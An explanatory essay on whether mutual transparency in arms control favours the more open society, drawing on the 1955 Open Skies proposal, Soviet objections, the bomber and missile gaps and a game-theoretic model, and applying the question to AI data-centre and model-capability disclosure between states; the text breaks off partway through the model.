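# Who gains from mutual transparency when one society is more open: Cold War inspection and AI

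## What does it mean for transparency to favour one side?

Mutual transparency is an arrangement in which rival states let each other see things they would normally keep secret, such as how many missiles they own or what stands on a military base. It is mainly used in arms control, where each party to an agreement wants evidence that the other is keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about it from the early years of the Cold War until the 1980s. More recently, it has come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, suggests that major powers, above all the United States and China, tell each other where their large AI data centres are and what their internal systems can do.

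Mutual transparency arrangements usually place the same duties on both sides, but one society may be much more open than the other to begin with. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which American and Soviet aircraft would observe each other's territory. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the reasoning was that the United States had more to gain than to lose if both countries became easier to see, because the Soviet Union was a closed society. If that is right, identical rules can still favour one side.

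### Open and closed societies

A society is open, as the term is used here, when a rival can learn a great deal about it without its government's consent, and closed when a rival can learn little that way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on economic, military and political affairs, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would want to visit. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military runs those sites and also helps to keep the regime in power. Inspection is riskier for the secretive state because inspectors have more left to discover there.

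A state's baseline knowledge is what it knows about its rival before any agreement. Some of it comes from newspapers, company accounts and scientific papers, and the rest comes from the state's own intelligence services. Baseline knowledge therefore depends on the state's ability to gather intelligence as well as on the rival's openness. A secretive country may be better known to a rival with good satellites than an equally secretive country is to a rival with none. Asymmetric openness means that one society can already learn more about its rival in these ways than the rival can learn about it.

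A country can also be very open about one subject and almost closed about another. Coe and Vaynman recount that between the world wars, the great powers could follow each other's battleship construction through spies and press reports, because the ships were enormous and took years to build. They had far more trouble judging air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. It is therefore safer to ask how open a society is about a particular subject than how open it is in general.

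### Transparency, inspection, verification and espionage

People often use these words loosely, and some of the quarrels over mutual transparency have turned on the differences between them.

Transparency is a broad term. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), equates it with openness and calls information transparent when it is neither classified nor withheld from the public. Governments also disclose things to each other that they do not publish, and arms control depends heavily on these confidential exchanges. Both public and confidential disclosures count as transparency between rivals.

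Inspection is one way to produce transparency. A state admits foreign people or instruments to look at something on its territory. Verification means checking whether a state has kept a specific commitment. The United Nations describes it as an "agreed process" with three phases, in which the parties monitor one another's activities, analyse what they have collected, and judge whether each state is complying. Verification does not require inspection. For example, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited warships but left each government to check the others by its own means. A government can also be transparent when there is no commitment to verify, as when it publishes its defence budget although no treaty limits it.

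Espionage is collecting information without the consent of the state that holds it. According to Coe and Vaynman, a government whose rival refuses all monitoring can still recruit spies, eavesdrop on electronic communications and take pictures from overhead. (They call a state "open" once it accepts monitoring, so even a very closed society can become open in their sense by signing a treaty.) Governments also use some of these methods to check compliance with treaties. Arms controllers call a state's own collection systems its national technical means, and UNIDIR counts them as a form of verification.

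Inspection differs from espionage because the host consents to it, though a spy and an invited inspector may take the same photograph of an airfield. An inspector who comes to count one type of missile will also walk past other weapons, and UNIDIR considers it inevitable that verification will gather some information unrelated to the agreement. It is harder to say whether a host that agreed to the count also consented to everything else the inspector noticed, and a suspicious host may conclude that the visit was espionage.

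### Why equal duties can produce unequal gains

Arms control normally follows a rule of reciprocity. Each party would like to see a lot of the other's affairs and show little of its own, but it gets the access it wants only by accepting equal intrusion in return. The rule makes procedures equal, such as the number of visits and the notice given before each one, but not what each side learns from the visits.

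As an invented example, suppose there are 100 relevant facts about each of two states. The closed state already knows 70 facts about its open rival, while the open state knows only 20 about the closed one. If they agree to inspections so thorough that each ends up knowing 80 facts about the other, the open state learns 60 new facts and the closed state learns 10.

Those increases are the added disclosure, or what an agreement reveals beyond baseline knowledge. The open state's advantage is 50 facts (60 minus 10), which equals the difference between the two baselines (70 minus 20). It would still be 50 if more intrusive inspections let each side know all 100 facts, because the open state would learn 80 and the closed state 30. Any agreement that brings both sides to the same level of knowledge, at or above what the closed state already knew, gives the open state the same lead in new facts.

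Before the agreement, the closed state knew 50 more facts about its rival than its rival knew about it. Afterwards, neither is ahead. The open state can call this fair because the two are now equal, while the closed state can call it unfair because it gave up an advantage and received almost nothing in return. Both descriptions are accurate, but the open state is judging the agreement by the position in which it leaves the parties, and the closed state is judging it by the change it makes.

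### Who decides what to show

The calculation assumed that inspectors could find whatever they were missing. This describes visitor-chosen inspection, in which the observing state decides where to look, within limits both states have agreed on. Under host-chosen disclosure, the observed state decides what to reveal, for example by handing over a list of its forces or arranging a tour.

If the same two states have the same baselines but each host chooses what to show, the closed state might show 2 new facts and the open state 5. The closed state would then learn more, so the advantage would shift from the open state to the closed one.

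| Invented example | Open state's knowledge of the closed state | Closed state's knowledge of the open state |
|---|---|---|
| Before any agreement | 20 | 70 |
| Visitor-chosen inspection | 80 (60 new) | 80 (10 new) |
| Host-chosen disclosure | 22 (2 new) | 75 (5 new) |

The last two rows describe the same two societies and differ only in who chooses what visitors see. When the visitors choose, the open state gains more because it had more to find out. When the hosts choose, the gains depend on how much each side is willing to show. The closed state revealed only 2 of its 80 undisclosed facts, while the open state revealed 5 of its 30. Unequal openness therefore doesn't determine by itself who gains, and a closed state that controls what visitors see may do rather well from an exchange with a more open rival.

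When the host chooses what to disclose, the visitor may also not believe it. *Defense Transparency*, a policy brief on the concept, argues that providing believable and relevant information takes a good deal of institutional and political work. Facts that the visitor cannot check may add less to the visitor's knowledge than the number of facts disclosed implies. But hosts do not control everything they reveal. Coe and Vaynman point out that even a voluntary report can let a rival draw conclusions about what it leaves out.

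Most real arrangements fall between the two. Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the host may cover certain equipment with shrouds, switch off computers or restrict visitors to designated areas, perhaps picked at random. The Open Skies Treaty, which later grew out of Eisenhower's idea, limits the instruments. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), states fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

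### What a disclosed fact is good for

The example's largest simplification is that it treats every fact as equally valuable. The 60 facts the open state learned could all be the sizes of barracks, while one of the 10 facts the closed state learned could be a gap in its rival's air defences. The open state would then be ahead by 50 facts but might well be worse off. A fact's value depends on how it can be used, and different uses help different parties.

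Transparency can benefit both sides when it reveals reassuring facts. If an inspector finds that a factory makes fertiliser and not nerve gas, the visiting state can stop preparing for a threat that does not exist. An honest host benefits at least as much, because verification lets it demonstrate its compliance and clear itself of unfounded suspicion. Only a state that is cheating, or that benefits from being feared, loses from this kind of disclosure.

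Coe and Vaynman observe that inspections meant to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also make that base easier to attack. The visitor can use what it saw to choose targets, which leaves the host less secure. The visitor gains more if it can act on the information. A precise location is more useful to a state with long-range missiles or skilled saboteurs than to one without them.

A rival can also copy what it has seen. Chemical companies worried about this when they faced inspection under the ban on chemical weapons, because an inspector checking that a plant was harmless might also learn a commercial process. According to UNIDIR, those early fears did not come true. Copying helps whichever party is behind in a given field, because a state that already has the better process learns little of value from seeing a worse one, even if it was secret.

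A few terms help explain why AI has made copying a larger worry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build them with compute (the chips and processing that train and run a model), training methods (the procedures by which a model learns from data) and large amounts of data. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they play an important part in determining what the model produces (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download.

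A rival that obtains a secret model's weights has, for most purposes, obtained the model. Training methods can also be easy to copy, since knowing that an approach works may save a competitor months of failed attempts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check rules on large-scale AI, lists weights, algorithms and data among the industry's most sensitive information.

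Many facts have more than one use, and are more useful for some purposes than others. The location of a data centre, for example, provides only a little reassurance, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, finding a data centre is a long way from establishing what it is used for. The address is most of what someone planning to attack or sabotage the building needs, but it is almost no help to an engineer who wants to copy the model inside.

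### Relative gain and joint gain

"Who gains" can refer to relative gain, which is how much better one side does than the other, or to joint gain, which is a reduction in risk or cost that leaves both sides better off than before. An agreement can favour one side and still be worth having for the joint gain.

Both sides can gain from transparency because rivals who cannot see each other tend to assume the worst. The lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) describes arms races as a cycle of action and reaction, in which each side builds up its forces in response to what it believes the other is preparing. Because the same weapons can be used for attack and defence, each side takes the other's buildup as evidence of hostile intent. In a crisis, lack of time and great uncertainty increase both the pressure to strike first and the danger of war by miscalculation.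 A fact that corrects an exaggerated fear can reduce these dangers for both governments, whichever one learns it.

The Open Skies proposal offered both shared gains and an advantage to the United States. According to *The Open Skies Treaty*, a background paper on the Federation of American Scientists website, observation flights would in principle have let both countries rely less on worst-case estimates. The paper adds that, before satellites, the flights were the only way for Washington to get intelligence it needed about military activity inside the Soviet Union. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and finds that policymakers have generally pursued several of them at once. So a government that expected to come out ahead may still have made its offer in good faith, and the offer may have been unfair even if it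 would have made both sides safer.

The two measures lead to different conclusions about a case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Counted in facts, the United States only lost, because it received no information in return. Bucknall and colleagues explain why sharing the designs still made sense. An accidental Soviet detonation could have led to war, so the United States had its own reasons to want Soviet weapons under better control, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of weapon design.

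That last condition was important. If the designs had exposed how American warheads worked, the relative loss might have outweighed the shared benefit, and the United States would probably have kept them to itself. A state may turn down an agreement that would make both sides safer if it expects the other side to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this difficulty the transparency–security trade-off.

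## What did the Soviet Union object to, and was it right?

Eisenhower presented Open Skies at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955 with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, and that each let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. At the end of August, according to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), American diplomats brought a more detailed plan to a United Nations disarmament subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Under this plan, each country would use its own aircraft and cameras and fly as often as it liked, with a representative of the host country on board. Observers on the ground would check the blueprints.

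Visitors would have chosen what to inspect, with very few limits. The plan did not restrict any weapons, so the flights would have had no commitment to verify. Eisenhower called it a beginning that would make disarmament easier to reach.

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told the meeting that the proposal seemed to have real merit. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Communist Party, told Eisenhower later that day that he disagreed, and Khrushchev's view prevailed. Over the next three years Soviet officials gave several reasons for refusing, some much better than others.

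### Espionage and targets

Khrushchev's best-known objection to Open Skies, that it was a "bald espionage plot", comes from Eisenhower's memoirs. They appeared eight years after the Geneva summit, so the wording may not be exact. But Soviet diplomats made much the same charge in public in 1957 and 1958, and there is little reason to doubt that Khrushchev made it in Geneva.

Taken literally, the charge was wrong, because under the American plan each government would have agreed to admit the other's aircraft. Khrushchev may have meant that the United States was asking for information its spies had failed to get. Whether that was true depends on what the Americans wanted from the flights, which their internal records partly show.

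Soviet officials also argued that aerial photographs would help American bombers find their targets. They made this case at length in a statement of 27 August 1957, recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957). The Western powers had just proposed flights over the whole of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government replied that American and NATO commanders wanted "the fullest possible information" about where its main industrial and communications centres were. It accused the United States of preparing an aggressive war, and argued that while the great powers distrusted each other so deeply, no peace-loving state could allow flights over its whole territory without endangering its security.

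The Soviet government was right about how the Americans could use the photographs. Pictures taken to check that no bombers were gathering at an airfield would also show where the airfield was. American experts believed in 1955 that their country was ahead in most military fields, which would have put it in a better position to use them.

Khrushchev's memoirs suggest the worry was real. In an excerpt published by TIME, he recalls conversations with Sergei Korolyov, the chief Soviet rocket designer, about the country's first intercontinental missile. It stood on a launching pad that looked like a huge tabletop, and Khrushchev feared an enemy could spot the pad from the air and destroy the missile before it took off. He suggested hiding missiles in covered shafts instead. The missile first flew in 1957, so this fear cannot explain what he said in Geneva, but it helps explain why he continued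 to object.

The accusation that the United States was planning a war is much less well supported. Eisenhower presented the flights as a way to prevent surprise attack, an aim the Soviet government shared. In May 1955 it had proposed posting observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of an attack.

Bulganin had raised a different objection in early August 1955, when he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that they could conceal anything. It is hard to see how useless photographs could also be dangerous, so the two objections are compatible only if the flights were better at finding some things than others. An aircraft can easily photograph a steelworks but miss a bomber inside a hangar, so the inspecting country could learn where to aim without being much reassured.

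### Inspection without disarmament

Boulden considers the lack of any arms reduction the main Soviet objection. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Geneva that autumn, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said his government could consider aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and ban atomic weapons. In April 1956 Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the subcommittee, complained that the Americans had separated inspection from any practical measure of disarmament.

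The history of the talks partly supports this complaint. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), an article for readers interested in American airpower, recounts that in 1952 the United States suggested limiting American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men each. American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but in May 1955 it accepted the higher figure. The United States would have had to strip its overseas bases to comply, and it put its earlier positions on hold. For a time that summer, the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, would talk about almost nothing except Open Skies. American officials called the flights a "gateway to disarmament" but could not agree among themselves on what should follow them.

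American officials were even less willing to give up nuclear weapons. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955), the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, record a discussion of them on 13 October. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American security depended on nuclear weapons and would indefinitely. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, did not dispute this, but said that for public relations reasons he could not tell the world that the weapons were here to stay. Stassen agreed that nobody should say so publicly. The Soviet Union was therefore right that the United States was offering inspection without a settled plan for disarmament.

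Molotov's alternative was not very realistic either. Both governments had admitted that they could not enforce a complete ban on atomic weapons, and the Air & Space Forces Association article concludes that his final stage would never have arrived. The Americans also had a good reason to want inspection first, since it is hard to negotiate a reduction in forces without knowing how large they are. But each government preferred the order that protected it if the other did not follow through. If the talks had broken down after the flights began, the United States would have kept the photographs. Under the Soviet plan, the Soviet Union could have kept its secrets until the end of the process.

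In 1956 the United States offered to reduce its forces to 2.5 million men, a cut of about 14 percent, and stopped insisting that aerial inspection come before everything else. By then Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious" and denying that they had anything to do with disarmament.

### American bases abroad

In a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September 1955, Bulganin also objected that the American plan left out forces and bases outside the two countries. He thought the flights should cover them as well, and that all states should submit their information to an international body. He wrote that the Soviet Union had no objection in principle to exchanging information about armed forces.

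This was a reasonable criticism of the original offer. The United States kept troops and aircraft in many allied countries, including some close to the Soviet border. If each superpower had inspected only the other's home territory, Soviet aircraft could not have photographed those forces.

The omission of overseas bases was also fairly easy to fix, and by October 1955 the United States had proposed covering them too. The Soviet government still objected. In August 1957 it complained that the Western plan exempted non-NATO countries that had foreign bases on their soil, and argued that this would put the Soviet Union and its allies at a disadvantage.

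### Did Soviet officials say that an open America had less to lose?

Soviet officials often complained that Western plans were unequal because they would leave out American bases or expose too much territory on the Soviet side. In the public statements described here, they did not argue that, because so much about the United States was already public, it would give up less.

Western analysts also argued that Open Skies was an unequal bargain. The Air & Space Forces Association article said it would give the United States much more intelligence than it gave the Soviet Union. According to the article, anyone who hired a private aeroplane could photograph 99 percent of American territory without much risk, and the Soviet Union had surely done so already. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy, because Soviet forces shot down aircraft that flew far beyond the border and camera balloons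 drifted with the wind.

This is the same reasoning as in the example of the 100 facts, with aerial photographs as the facts. The article gave it as "the real reason" for the Soviet refusal, though it also said that Americans could not know what the Soviets were thinking. It suggested that the Soviet government also did not want its labour camps photographed, another reason no Soviet official would have given openly.

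Soviet leaders may well have thought about their advantage in secrecy without mentioning it. They could not have said that the United States had less to lose without admitting that they were hiding more. Accusing the Americans of espionage or of planning an attack let them refuse the flights without drawing attention to Soviet secrecy. This explanation of their silence is plausible, but it is an inference, so the argument about openness should be treated as a possible reason for the refusal rather than a stated one.

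### How far the Soviet Union was willing to go

The Soviet Union never accepted flights over its whole territory while the arms race continued, but it did offer to allow them over part of Europe. On 17 November 1956, Bulganin sent Eisenhower a declaration proposing aerial photography within 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. The proposal was a real change of position, and it came only weeks after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising. Eisenhower replied that his government was studying the idea carefully.

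The offer was less generous to the Americans than it may sound, because it would have opened almost none of the Soviet Union to Western aircraft. The zone would have reached 800 kilometres east of the border between the two Germanies, roughly to the Soviet border, covering East Germany, Czechoslovakia and most of Poland. It would not have included any of the United States either.

The two governments exchanged more detailed plans in the spring of 1957. On 9 April the United States proposed one zone in Europe and another covering Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union replied on 30 April that the European zone included too much of the Warsaw Pact and too little of NATO, and proposed moving the zone's centre closer to the line dividing Germany. It also proposed enlarging the Far Eastern zone, so that the United States could inspect 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory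 and the Soviet Union 7,063,000 of American territory.

The two areas differ by less than 1 percent, but they would not have exposed the two countries equally. The Soviet Union would have opened about a third of its roughly 22.4 million square kilometres, and the United States about three quarters of its roughly 9.4 million. The Soviet area was also in the east, far from Moscow and most Soviet industry. Boulden notes that much of the argument over zones concerned this kind of difference, because a large area with few military or industrial sites is less useful to an inspector than an equal area full of them.

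The Soviet Union could argue that a fair rule should take account of its size. Its April proposal noted that it had much more territory than the United States and very long frontiers, and an American memorandum published by the State Department conceded that the point had "a certain validity". Equal zones are one way to balance an inspection agreement, but negotiators must first decide whether the zones should be equal in area, in share of each country, or in what they contain.

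The talks came close to agreement but failed. Washington disliked the Soviet plan for Europe partly because a zone built around the dividing line could help make the division of Germany permanent. In May, Dulles suggested starting in the Arctic, where politics would matter less and inspectors could practice. On 2 August, the Western powers formally offered the Soviet Union a choice: flights over all of North America and the Soviet Union, or flights over the Arctic alone. Either option also required the Soviet Union to accept a zone in Europe.

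In its reply of 27 August, the Soviet government called the larger plan a trick. It also dismissed the Arctic zone, arguing that flights over barren, thinly populated land would reveal nothing useful for disarmament or for preventing a surprise attack. It claimed to have already compromised with the West by accepting aerial photography in particular zones. It said that once the powers had banned nuclear weapons, cut their forces and given up their foreign bases, the obstacles to flights over whole countries would disappear by themselves.

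The Arctic proposal came up again in April 1958, after the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council that American bombers were flying across the Arctic towards its territory. The United States responded by proposing inspection of all land north of the Arctic Circle and an area on both sides of the Bering Strait. The United Nations secretary-general, unusually, spoke in favour. On 2 May, ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the resolution, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, arguing that the inspection flights would do little to prevent surprise attack and were an attempt at espionage.

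The Soviet Union's charge of espionage was hard to reconcile with its claim eight months earlier that Arctic flights were useless. The 1958 zone was somewhat larger and took in more of the Soviet Pacific coast, which may explain part of the difference. But the Soviet government also claimed to fear an attack in this region, and the inspections would have let it watch for American bombers there.

### What the Americans wanted from the offer

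Open Skies came out of a meeting of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to Eisenhower, organised at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. The panel believed that the United States had a military lead that might shrink over the next five years. It recommended mutual inspection as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If the Soviets failed, the United States could begin a large military spending programme to keep its lead.

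The panel also wanted the knowledge inspection would bring, because nobody could design an arms control system without it. So the Soviet Union was right that the Americans hoped to collect information, but the Americans had never hidden this. A Soviet refusal would also be useful to them, because it would help justify an American buildup.

Dulles hesitated at first but, according to Boulden, came to support the idea because it offered "drama and substance" without any risk to the United States. In an account the State Department later published, the American diplomat Livingston Merchant wrote that nobody argued against the idea when Eisenhower's advisers discussed it the evening before the speech. They mainly debated whether Eisenhower should present it alone or as part of a longer statement on disarmament. They do not seem to have worried that Soviet flights would reveal too much about the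 United States.

Dulles was more candid at the National Security Council that October. He said that the offer was mainly a way to change the atmosphere of the world and was not really a technical proposal. It had put the Russians "on the hook", because they would find it awkward to either accept or refuse. Stassen had suggested trying out the flights in a strip perhaps 100 or 200 miles wide. Dulles was doubtful, partly because the Soviet Union might gladly accept the small plan in order to avoid the large one. (The United States did propose a small test area the following year.)

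These remarks make Open Skies look more like a contest for world opinion than an espionage plot. They lend some support to the Soviet Union's 1957 complaint that Western inspection plans were a trick to distract from disarmament. But Dulles was not speaking for everyone. Stassen thought even a small trial might lead the Soviet Union to accept the whole plan, which suggests that he, at least, wanted an agreement.

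The same meeting showed that the United States, though willing to let Soviet aircraft photograph its whole territory, also had secrets it did not want foreigners to study. Britain had proposed an international group of scientists to study how to detect the production of nuclear material. Admiral Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted Britain to withdraw the proposal because the United States would not be able to share some of its information with such a group. He preferred that each country use its own scientists.

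The best evidence for the Soviet suspicion comes from the covert programmes that the United States was preparing at the time. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Air Force asked the department on 28 June 1955, about three weeks before Eisenhower spoke in Geneva, to cooperate in a balloon operation against the Soviet bloc, later called Genetrix. The United States lacked photographs of the Soviet interior, so the planners wanted to release camera-carrying balloons from Europe and let the wind take them east across the Soviet Union. The Air Force had given the job to the Strategic Air Command, which also operated the American nuclear bombers. Early in 1956 the United States launched hundreds of the balloons under the pretence of studying the weather.

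Eisenhower had also approved a secret high-altitude aircraft, the U-2, in November 1954. *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* quotes him as saying that he would give Open Skies one try and fly the U-2 if the Soviet Union refused. He apparently saw them as alternative ways to get similar information. The United States was trying to obtain by agreement what it would otherwise collect in secret, which is probably what Khrushchev meant by espionage.

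But the covert programmes do not prove that the offer was dishonest. If the Soviet Union had accepted, it would have gained the same right to fly over the United States, and the Americans would have had much less need for balloons and spy planes. Refusing did not keep American cameras out. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the flights continued until a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960. Two weeks later Khrushchev (1960), in *Summit Conference Statement*, accused the United States of making espionage its official policy. Eisenhower answered that espionage was a "distasteful necessity" in a world where nations distrusted each other's intentions, and said he would propose aerial surveillance by the United Nations.

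### What General Twining saw in Moscow

General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, thought that a different kind of exchange would favour the Soviet Union. He led an American delegation there from 23 June to 1 July 1956, after the Soviet government invited officers from 28 countries to its annual air show. In *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, he told Eisenhower on 5 July that his hosts seemed to think they had been fairly open. They had shown more than they used to, but still much less than anyone could openly learn about American air forces.

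The Soviet officers let the Americans look closely only at equipment that the Americans probably already knew about or that mattered little in modern air combat. The delegation saw a Soviet version of a British jet engine and a factory that made transport planes. Twining met "a blank wall" on long-range bomber production, guided missiles, nuclear weapons, and the size and location of Soviet forces. He learned enough to refine some American estimates of Soviet aircraft performance, and he came home more convinced that the Soviet Union was closing the technological gap. But he learned nothing new of importance about the current strength of its air force.

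Twining concluded that if Soviet officers visited the United States in return, they would certainly learn useful things about American equipment and techniques. The Americans would gain only if the Soviet Union agreed to show them more. He also believed Soviet leaders wanted to exchange visits on their own terms as an answer to Open Skies, which they were still rejecting.

Each side claimed that the other would gain, and both could be right because they were talking about different arrangements. Under Open Skies, American pilots would have chosen where to look, while in Moscow, Soviet officials chose what the Americans saw.

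Twining's evidence is weak because he had seen only one side of an exchange and was predicting what Soviet visitors would learn in the United States. His own service would have hosted them and could have shown them as little as he had seen in Moscow. Twining himself recommended a trial of visits under military supervision, on condition that the Soviet Union became more forthcoming. He wanted the United States to control the visits so that it would come to know as much about Soviet air power as the Soviet Union knew about American air power.

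Like the open state in the example of the 100 facts, he was therefore asking for both sides to end up with equal knowledge, and he was willing to make the visits unequal to achieve that.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the summer of 1955, the Soviet Union was hiding how few long-range bombers it had. *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* describes an air display that July at which Soviet pilots flew the same new jet bombers past spectators several times, so Western observers reported many more aircraft than there were. In May, American intelligence had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 600 long-range bombers by 1960. After the summer's displays, analysts more than doubled the figure.

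Khrushchev repeated the bluff with missiles. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, he boasted that his factories were producing missiles in great numbers. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Americans called these supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap, and neither existed.

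| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers in 1960 | 600, then more than 1,200 | Under 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles in 1961 | Perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About 4 ready for use |

(Historians differ slightly on the later counts, depending on which aircraft and launching pads they include, but the forecasts were far too high on any reckoning.)

Secrecy helped the Soviet Union in two ways. It made a small force look large, which may have discouraged an attack and gave Khrushchev more weight in disputes with the West. It also made the force harder to destroy. Four missiles on open launching pads are very vulnerable once an enemy knows where they are, so the Soviet objection about targets was strongest while the force was this weak. Khrushchev could hardly explain this without revealing the weakness.

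Secrecy was also expensive. In 1956 the American Congress gave the Air Force more money for bombers than Eisenhower had requested. John F. Kennedy attacked the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and the United States then built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The buildup had other causes, including rivalry between the armed services and a wish for missiles that could survive a first strike, but the exaggerated estimates made a smaller programme harder to justify. American taxpayers paid for some weapons to match a threat that did not exist, and the Soviet Union then had to face a much larger American arsenal.

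Spying eventually corrected the estimates, but its secret findings did less to calm the arms race than agreed inspection might have done. In 1956, U-2 photographs showed far fewer bombers at Soviet airfields than expected. Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights, so the public argument continued after he had good reason to think the danger was exaggerated. Photographs taken under an Open Skies agreement might have revealed roughly the same facts, but they would have been much easier to use in public.

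The missile gap lasted until satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made the American advantage public in a speech in Virginia. He said the United States had about 600 heavy bombers and many other nuclear forces. Even after a surprise attack, he said, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts.

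The speech ended the bluff and left Khrushchev worse off than if he had never boasted, because he now faced a growing American force and had little to match it. Historians often count this among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. Flights in 1955 could have corrected the estimates years earlier and perhaps prevented part of the buildup in both countries. They would also have shown the Strategic Air Command where the few Soviet bombers were based, when the United States had far more bombers to attack them with.

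## Why can inspection weaken the side that is inspected?

Inspection that reassures a rival may also help it attack. Open Skies posed this problem for the Soviet Union, and Coe and Vaynman build their theory of arms control around it. Rivals seldom agree to stop an arms race, even though they could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that means to keep its word could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere. They use a mathematical model to explain why such a state might refuse.

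### How the model works

The model has two states. The arming state might secretly build weapons, and the monitor wants to prevent this. They are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in every period. Both care less about later periods. If each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, all periods together are worth 10 (1 divided by 1 − 0.9).

Each period has up to four steps:

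1. The monitor either offers a division or takes costly action, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a military buildup of its own. The model treats all of these as conflict, which ends the game.
2. If the monitor makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. In the example used here, trying costs 0.05 and has a 0.1 chance of success.
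4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone can see it. If it fails, the monitor has some chance of discovering that the arming state tried, and inspection raises that chance.

The last ingredient is what each state would get from a conflict. Inspection can change this, because inspectors may learn things that would help the monitor fight. These values, like the other numbers in the example, are invented:

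| Situation | Conflict is worth, to the arming state | Conflict is worth, to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors, not yet armed | 4 | 4 |
| Inspectors learn a little of military use | 3.5 | 5 |
| Inspectors learn a lot of military use | 3 | 6 |
| Newly armed | 6 | 2 |

Without an agreement, the arming state will try to arm. Success would raise its conflict value from 4 to 6, and the monitor would then have to offer it a better division to avoid a fight. The attempt has a 0.1 chance of gaining 2 in the next period, which is worth 0.18 now, well above its cost of 0.05.

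The monitor could attack first, but that would bring it only 4. It does better to put up with the arming, which leaves it with about 5.74. (The attempts cost about 0.26 on average before one succeeds, which leaves 9.74 of the original 10. The monitor gives the arming state the 4 it could get by fighting and keeps the rest.)

### A deal without inspection

An agreement not to arm would save the 0.26. The monitor can offer some or all of this saving to the arming state as a reward for restraint, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the arming state cheating. The deal holds if the arming state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

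δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor (0.9), λ the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds (0.1), k the cost of an attempt (0.05), and τ the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt. S is the saving (0.26), and G is what the arming state gains by becoming armed (2). The right-hand side, the temptation to cheat, equals 0.13.

If the monitor has a 0.3 chance of detecting cheating, a cheating state expects to lose about 0.09, which is too little to deter it, so the deal fails. At 0.5 the expected loss is just over 0.13, and the deal holds. The exact threshold is a detection chance of 0.499. An open society may already give its rival that chance of detecting cheating, in which case the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

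### A deal with inspection

Suppose now that the arming state is a closed society, where the monitor has only a 0.3 chance of detecting cheating, and that inspection would raise the chance to 0.6. That is enough to deter secret cheating. But the deal must meet a second condition, because either state could break it openly. The monitor could use what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and then try to arm. Coe and Vaynman show that the deal survives only if:

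1 + δM − k + δ[λA + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is the monitor's conflict value while its inspectors have access, A is the arming state's conflict value once it is armed (6), and V is what the arming state would get without a deal (4). The right-hand side is the total available (10).

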